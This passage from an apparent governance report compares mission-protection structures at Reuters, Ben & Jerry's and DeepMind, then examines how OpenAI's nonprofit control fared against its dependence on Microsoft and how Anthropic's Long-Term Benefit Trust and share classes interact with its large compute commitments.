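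Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum had already declared the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, unfit to serve, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Mittal rejected the accusation. Magnum then introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made Mittal and other long-serving directors ineligible while the board's lawsuit was pending.

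Magnum imposed the limit at Ben & Jerry's during a dispute with the people it removed, and presented it as good governance. Nine-year limits aren't unusual in themselves, and the trustees of Thomson Reuters have one too. But their limit applies equally to everyone, and the company can't use it to choose their replacements because its board has only one representative on their nomination committee.

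### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that Google wouldn't use their technology for military purposes, and an ethics board, whose members Google never named. The founders later sought a separate legal structure for the laboratory, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement.

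DeepMind had little to bargain with. Alphabet, Google's parent, supplied its revenue, capital and computing power. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could threaten to resign, but most of the staff would have lost access to Google's chips if they followed. Google had also funded DeepMind's research for years and expected to use it, so it had an understandable reason to refuse DeepMind more independence.

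The separate structure might have protected the promise about military use. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Hassabis may have changed his mind about military use, but no independent body had the power to object if he had not.

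Parts of DeepMind's mission survived without a lock. In July 2021, months after the talks ended, DeepMind released a free database of protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system. Google had no obvious reason to object, since the database brought it prestige and cost it little.

### What separates the three cases

| | Reuters | Ben & Jerry's | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant partner | A customer, LSEG | Its parent, Unilever and then Magnum | Its parent, Google |
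| Partner's share | 47% of revenue | Control of nearly all money and operations | Nearly all revenue, capital and compute |
| Replacement time | Probably over five years | No way to leave without the parent's consent | Years, and only by starting again |
| Who can enforce the mission | Trustees and press associations | The independent board, in court | Nobody |
| Guaranteed income | Until 2048 | None for the business as a whole | None |
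| Formal control | Held, but over fewer businesses | Failed in 2025, when Magnum changed who could serve | Never obtained |
| Mission under pressure | Reporting held, but distribution in China didn't | The parent overrode the board on Israel | Some open science survived, but not the pledge on weapons |
| Business | Survives | Survives as a brand inside Magnum | Survives as part of Google |

Ben & Jerry's had a contract and a board that sued twice to enforce it, but Unilever could still sell the Israeli business and decide to replace the chief executive while the lawyers argued. A court can award damages years later, but it will rarely run a company in the meantime. Reuters' trustees have better legal tools, since each of them can enforce the deed personally and Thomson Reuters has to pay their legal costs. Some of their powers also work without a court, which may matter more. For example,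 Thomson Reuters can't complete a sale of Reuters until the trustees have signed.

Guaranteed income helped Reuters survive its quarrels with Refinitiv. After the Hong Kong investigation in 2019, Refinitiv couldn't cut its payments below the $325 million a year it had promised. Mozilla, whose contracts with Google have to be renewed, has no such protection. In return for the guarantee, Reuters gave Refinitiv exclusive rights, which Refinitiv used to oppose the paywall. A laboratory that signs a long compute contract for security could face the same trade-off if the contract restricts which other clouds it may use or how it may sell its models.

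Operational control seems to matter most. Neither the trustees nor LSEG runs Reuters, and its own editors decide what to publish. At Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind, the parent controlled the people and money that any mission decision needed. However, these are only three companies, and LSEG is a customer whereas Unilever and Google were owners, so the comparison can't show how much of Reuters' independence comes from the special share and how much from not being owned by LSEG. An AI laboratory that rents its compute is closer to Reuters' position, as long as its cloud company doesn't also gain control of its operations.

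## Did nonprofit control of OpenAI withstand its dependence on Microsoft?

DeepMind's founders never obtained a body that could overrule Google. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive from the start, and in November 2023 it did so against the wishes of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier. The events are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The 2026 trial made many private messages public, and the main participants testified under oath.

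### How Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In its first years OpenAI could change suppliers easily, and in early 2018 this gave it leverage over Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, traced the early deals in January 2026 after reading more than 200 of the court documents. OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, which supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Microsoft offered to donate $50 million of computing over three years, and OpenAI moved. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could play the video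 game Dota 2. Microsoft's executives thought the cost too high, so OpenAI used Google. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Microsoft's cloud, Azure, on the way out.

Larger models made computing much more expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and became the exclusive cloud provider with a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had no vote on the board. Its licence excluded AGI, which the nonprofit would govern, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

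Two of this mission lock's protections were weaker than they looked. The first was the profit cap. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". The second was the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit could choose the directors, but an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. These included mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them alone.

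Microsoft's money influenced OpenAI's work from the beginning. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which a Chinese business magazine summarised in 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), recounts that Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing systems and wanted a research assistant that could read and explain books. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger language model partly to win his approval for the investment. After the deal, some members of the team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

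OpenAI became more accommodating as Microsoft's investments grew. While negotiating a further investment in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022 the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million of revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. The company enlarged its sales operation. This is unusually direct evidence that a supplier's financing influenced a mission-locked company's priorities, although OpenAI also needed revenue for its own reasons.

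The nonprofit's board knew little of what was happening at OpenAI. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total commitment to about $13 billion.

### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday, November 16, the board told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that it would dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. Four of the six directors had made the decision: Toner, McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

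On Friday, November 17, Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned from the company that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, a head of research, and several colleagues.

On Saturday, November 18, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his team. Sutskever later testified that OpenAI's board, meanwhile, had discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI.

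On Sunday, November 19, talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

On Monday, November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all OpenAI employees. Murati, who had told the board about problems with Altman's management, signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after dismissing Altman.

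On Tuesday, November 21, Altman exchanged texts with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible directors. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, without a seat on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo as directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

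Microsoft's part in choosing the new board became clearer at the trial, when GeekWire published the names redacted from earlier copies of the messages. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that both candidates had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI appointed her the following March.

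But Microsoft didn't get everything it asked for. Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions, which is legally correct. In practice, the old directors were negotiating their own departure while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud provider, screened candidates with Altman, whom they had dismissed. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

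### Why did the board back down?

Microsoft's leverage is the most obvious explanation. This was the dangerous case in the earlier bargaining model, where the supplier can hire the staff after a separation. Microsoft already had the computers that ran OpenAI's models and a licence to the models themselves. Nadella testified that the technology would not have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match pay and unvested shares. That is more than $32 million per employee, over three times what it later paid per Inflection employee, but Microsoft could easily afford it.

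Nadella was probably sincere in calling the option of hiring OpenAI's staff "definitely not my preferred thing". He feared that they would otherwise join a competitor, but a working OpenAI was worth more to Microsoft than a very expensive new department. In the published messages, Microsoft prepared to hire people but didn't threaten to withdraw computing power. It didn't need to, because once it had promised everyone a job, the employees themselves could threaten to leave.

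The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his conduct. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. This explanation depends on the first, because Microsoft's promise to match their shares reduced what they would lose by leaving. Without that promise, resigning could have cost many of them most of their wealth.

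A third explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. It didn't consult Microsoft, gave Murati less than a day to prepare, and never told staff or investors what Altman had concealed. Nadella testified that directors gave him no clear answers. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If the board had presented its evidence on Friday, it might have kept the support of some senior staff. But Murati and Sutskever knew much of that evidence and still signed the letter, so a better explanation might not have been enough.

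In 2024 the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board. It concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. These findings explain why the board acted but not much about why it failed. The review is also open to doubt because Taylor and Summers, who had become directors as part of Altman's return, oversaw it, and because OpenAI published only a summary.

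Trust and safety are hard to separate when a company's directors rely on executives to tell them about risks. In a deposition played at the trial, Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had approved letting a new model skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If she is right, even a board that cared only about safety would have had reason to worry about Altman's candour.

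The revolt began before Microsoft announced its offer on Sunday night. Senior researchers resigned on Friday, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had declared their loyalty to Altman and Brockman. This timing suggests that loyalty, money and the board's silence explain why so many people objected. Microsoft's offer best explains why the directors couldn't wait for the anger to pass, because from Monday nearly the whole staff could move to Microsoft, which had the same computers and a licence to the same models.

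The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit didn't settle whether OpenAI or Microsoft had betrayed OpenAI's mission. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and that Microsoft had helped them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that on May 18, 2026, the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had helped them. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

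### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and concentrated on charitable work in health, education and science. The main reason was that OpenAI needed capital. Sutskever testified that without funding "there is no big computer", and investors didn't want capped returns. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of its promised investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

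The nonprofit's own directors had backed the plan, so no one had to overrule the board. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities on the public's behalf, and they objected. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would remain in control, and it completed the new structure on October 28.

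Microsoft also had to agree. Michael Wetter, one of its executives, testified that its rights over "Major Decisions" covered the conversion, although it had "zero voting rights" on the board. The two companies published the terms they had reached in a joint statement by OpenAI (2025):

- Microsoft supported the recapitalisation and received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, or about ten times what it had invested. The new structure had no cap on its returns.
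- OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.
- Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute, which had replaced its exclusive position in January 2025.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI.
- If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

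The last two changes removed an unusual protection. Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit's board could in principle have declared that OpenAI had reached AGI and kept the technology from Microsoft. This was the closest thing in the contracts to a mission-based exit clause. It might have been hard to use, since Microsoft would surely have sued, but a dependent company gains some leverage from a right its partner fears. OpenAI gave it up in a negotiation where it needed Microsoft's consent.

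### What the attorneys general required

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them.

Delaware and California made their approval conditional on promises set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, which is much stricter than the balancing duty in ordinary Delaware law. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair,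 the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all the board's meetings.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create most new classes of shares that could vote for directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. OpenAI must also report publicly on its mission every year, and its executives must be available to meet California officials quarterly. Unlike Inflection and AppHarvest, OpenAI therefore has an outside authority that can enforce its mission without owning shares.

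The list of decisions that need the Foundation's approval doesn't mention compute contracts, borrowing from suppliers or non-exclusive licences. A licence-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Inflection might therefore need no approval unless it counted as a sale of material assets. The memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares, so the mission lock still depends on directors wanting to keep it.

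Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that includes a former OpenAI employee, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. The Foundation's clearest powers now concern safety and the choice of directors. It has no general right to govern AGI, and the mission doesn't take priority over profit in decisions such as lobbying.

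The group also pointed out that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. If all shares count equally, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would take the votes of about 90% of the shares held by others, which is impossible without Microsoft. New share issues will weaken this protection as they dilute the Foundation's 26% stake.

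The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. In May 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Foundation directors deciding whether to replace PBC directors for neglecting the mission would mostly be judging themselves. Delaware and California required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the recapitalisation, but two people out of eight can't outvote the rest. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. It did try in November 2023, but the attempt failed within days.

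The Foundation also had few resources for most of this period. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. A committee of part-time directors can order a company to halt a release, but it needs expert staff to judge when to do so.

### How OpenAI found other suppliers

OpenAI had begun to spread its computing purchases across more suppliers before the recapitalisation. It agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years and up to $22.4 billion from CoreWeave. In November 2025, days after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended, it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It also agreed to buy chips from AMD, which gave it warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares that it can exercise as purchases and other targets are met. With Broadcom, it arranged to develop its own chip, which PitchBook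 (2026) did not expect to lower its costs before 2027.

Stargate, OpenAI's venture with SoftBank and Oracle, plans to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. These projects can eventually replace some of what Microsoft provides, but many haven't been built yet.

OpenAI went further in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it, most of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its cloud contract with Amazon. But OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still limited what Amazon could sell. In a joint statement issued the same day as the deals, Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the system handles each request without remembering earlier ones. Amazon could offer a service that keeps track of a task over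 time, but any stateless requests arising from that partnership would still run on Azure. Microsoft would also keep receiving part of the revenue from OpenAI's deals with other clouds.

Most of these restrictions lasted only two more months. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, though it still runs until 2032, and allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud. Azure remains the primary cloud, and products will appear there first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, which The Information, a technology news site, put at $38 billion. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI wouldn't end them.

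Microsoft had its own reasons to loosen the relationship. Nadella testified that the investment meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. In January 2023 Smith told Microsoft's board to expect a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. By January 2026 OpenAI, which was still losing money, accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog (work contracted but not yet delivered), or roughly $280 billion. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would lose many of those sales and much of the value of its shares in OpenAI. Letting OpenAI sell through other clouds makes it more likely to earn enough to pay Microsoft.

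This mutual dependence protects OpenAI better than it was protected in 2023, but the dependence is unequal. Microsoft is profitable and has other customers for its data centres, while OpenAI needs outside money every year. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that investor interest had fallen short and that OpenAI had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion.

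OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed a draft confidentially, which lets American regulators comment before the public can read it. In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Unlike with Anthropic, the public therefore can't read a full account of OpenAI's supply contracts or the Foundation's rights.

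OpenAI has told investors in a document that its relationship with Microsoft is a risk. The document describes Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Particle News, which summarised the same document, put OpenAI's total compute commitments at about $665 billion up to 2030.

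### The tests before and after 2025

| | November 2023 | After the 2025 recapitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's share of compute | Nearly all | Still the largest supplier in 2025, but falling |
| Replacement time | Probably more than a year | Months for some of it, years for the rest |
| Formal control | Held, but three of the four directors who used it had to leave | Held over directors and safety, but no longer over the whole business |
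| Mission under pressure | The board reversed its decision within four days | Stronger powers over releases, with no well-documented test |
| Business | Survived, though it came close to losing its staff | Survives, but depends on new investment |

Microsoft's current share of OpenAI's compute spending is hard to measure. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, but that figure covers the cost of serving customers and not all of OpenAI's research. Future purchases look more balanced. If the whole $250 billion Azure commitment fell before 2030, it would be about 38% of the $665 billion total. The time OpenAI would need to replace Azure has improved less. OpenAI now has contracts, software and staff in place at several clouds, but none of them has enough idle chips to take over everything that runs on Azure.

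The formal control test gives a misleading result for 2023. The nonprofit held the same powers on November 22 as on November 16, so the ownership structure passes the test, but the board that had used those powers had been replaced and the CEO it had dismissed was back. The directors had clear legal authority, but they lost because they could not run a laboratory without staff, and the staff could leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers.

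OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 mainly because two state officials insisted on it. Its own board had been willing to give up control, and Microsoft, which could have blocked the conversion, used that power to negotiate better commercial terms. Microsoft did not necessarily want to weaken the nonprofit. OpenAI's need for capital would have created much the same pressure with any large investor, and SoftBank's deadline pressured the company at least as directly.

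Whether the mission held in 2023 depends on why the board dismissed Altman. If the review is right that safety was not the issue, his return may have harmed the mission little, and the company's collapse might have harmed it more. Sceptics can reply that the mission required a board able to remove an executive it couldn't trust, and that OpenAI's board lost this ability in practice. The sceptics' argument is stronger, because a future board would remember what happened to its predecessor before trying to remove an executive.

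The Safety and Security Committee might do better than the 2023 board because its main power is narrower. Halting one model would anger Microsoft and other partners, but it wouldn't remove a popular chief executive or threaten the value of everyone's shares in the same way, and employees might support it. The committee would also have the backing of two attorneys general, which the 2023 directors lacked. But a long delay could cost OpenAI revenue that it needs for its compute commitments, and most of the directors who would have to deal with that shortfall also sit on the Foundation's board.

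## Can Anthropic's trust protect its mission across several compute suppliers?

In November 2023 one company supplied nearly all of OpenAI's compute and could afford to hire nearly all of its staff. Anthropic has more suppliers and a different kind of mission lock. Trustees separate from its board choose most of its directors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. But Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $900 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

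### Who elects the directors after the listing?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, Anthropic (2026) announced, on top of its suppliers' $26 billion. The company now has five classes of common stock, whose rights Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

- Class T is one share, and it belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven, and has no claim on profits.
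- Class F is also one share. It belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, and has no claim on profits.
- Class A is the stock the public can buy. All of it together carries the other 49.9%.
- Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
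- Class E belongs to employees other than the founders. It has votes on a few matters and no claim on profits.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the first two powers together as if they were shares of one vote. The founders win any general vote, but this gives them only three board seats. The trust fills the other four, although one of these appointments needs further approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

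New share issues can't dilute the founders' 50.1%, and they keep it even if they give away most of their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80%. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. After that, the board splits into three groups that serve three-year terms, so that an outsider can't replace it in a single year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that most large American companies have moved away from this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

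The trust's share has no expiry date. Four of the five trustee seats are filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so the founders get advance warning but no veto. Suppliers have no role in choosing trustees, and management can't simply remove trustees it dislikes, as Magnum did with Ben & Jerry's directors.

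The trust hasn't always used its full power. It has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of those seats was empty in early October. The trust's three directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Shareholders had elected the other three, including Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. The founders therefore had the advantage in any evenly split vote, which the trust could have ended by filling the seat.

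### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented the trust as an experiment that might need correcting. It wanted trustees with no financial interest in the company to help directors weigh profit against the public benefit at critical moments. The outside lawyers who designed the trust made a similar case in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), describing the stockholders' power as a failsafe against trustees who misused theirs.

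Critics thought the failsafe might be strong enough to make the trust meaningless. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitored AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but identified the same weakness, which the magazine called a "kill switch". The post by loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The power to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

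Anthropic published the trust agreement on October 26 as an exhibit to its registration statement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Class E matters here because the founders' share decides general votes by itself, but they need the employees' agreement to override the trustees, since the employees' shares carry a vote on certain protections.

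If that reading is right, suppliers have no direct way to remove the trust. Their Class N shares carry no vote on such matters, though Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a vote on charter changes that would harm its own rights. When a supplier sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Critics' earlier fear that large investors could abolish the trust therefore has less basis now, because a supplier would have to persuade the founders and the employees.

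Employees' votes could either weaken or protect Anthropic's trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's could help overrule their trustees by voting. Employees who cared about the mission could also stop founders who wanted to weaken the trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E shares, so a supplier that also competes with Anthropic can't gain votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

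Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but a mission lock that depends on their agreement offers little protection against them, though it should protect better against outsiders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because its right to elect a majority of the board would outlast theirs.

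### What the trust can stop and what it only hears about

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who can say no when profit and mission conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust stops decisions through the directors it elects.

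Those directors can veto major decisions. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger or charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so four directors could block a sale to Google or an attempt to drop Anthropic's benefit status, even if the founders wanted it. They could also refuse a large compute contract that came to the board, or dismiss the chief executive. The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. However, directors must use their own judgment on behalf of the company and can't simply take orders from the trustees. If the trustees disagree with them, the trust can replace them but can't vote in their place.

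The trustees have less say in the company's day-to-day dealings. In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Trustees can give advice, and notice lets them object or change directors, but it doesn't let them refuse the action. Managers would normally handle a supplier's price increase, a late delivery of chips or a decision to draw on a partner's financing, perhaps with the board if the sum were large. By the time trustees had replaced a director over such a decision, Anthropic might already have signed the contract.

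Mowshowitz considers the trust a good-governance body more than an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees built a career in AI safety research, which supports his view. People with experience running institutions may be better than technical experts at resisting a chief executive. But if a cloud company pressed Anthropic to release a model early, the trustees would have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous it was. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the listing is expected to put the structure under increasing pressure.

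### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that these commitments are take-or-pay, but that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Cape Fear Advisors compared a year's payments under each contract with the supplier's own revenue, and this comparison also gives a rough idea of how long the cloud contracts last.

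| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Approximate length | Terms for leaving | Yearly payments as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 7 years | Minimum due even if Anthropic uses less | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 10 years | Minimum due even if Anthropic uses less | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 6 to 8 years | Minimum due even if Anthropic uses less | 2.1% |
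| Broadcom | More than $160 billion in the October draft | Years, with quarterly rent | A lease, with remedies if Anthropic doesn't pay | 39% |
| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Firm only until spring 2027 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period | 63% |

The last column roughly shows how much losing Anthropic as a customer would hurt each supplier. The lost sales would barely affect Google, Amazon and Microsoft but would greatly affect Broadcom and SpaceX.

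Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they counted different things:

- The $417 billion in Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, covers future leases of compute and infrastructure.
- The $475 billion that Kahn reported covers purchases from cloud companies. It is probably the other main part of the same total, since the two figures add up to $892 billion.
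- Forlini gave $567 billion as the most Anthropic planned to spend on compute, based on the first public filing.
- The $750 billion in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, comes from an earlier draft and includes up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating.
- The $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment covers commitments of every kind. About $213.8 billion of it is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out.

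The last amendment before the listing, on November 10, raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur about half of this, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030.

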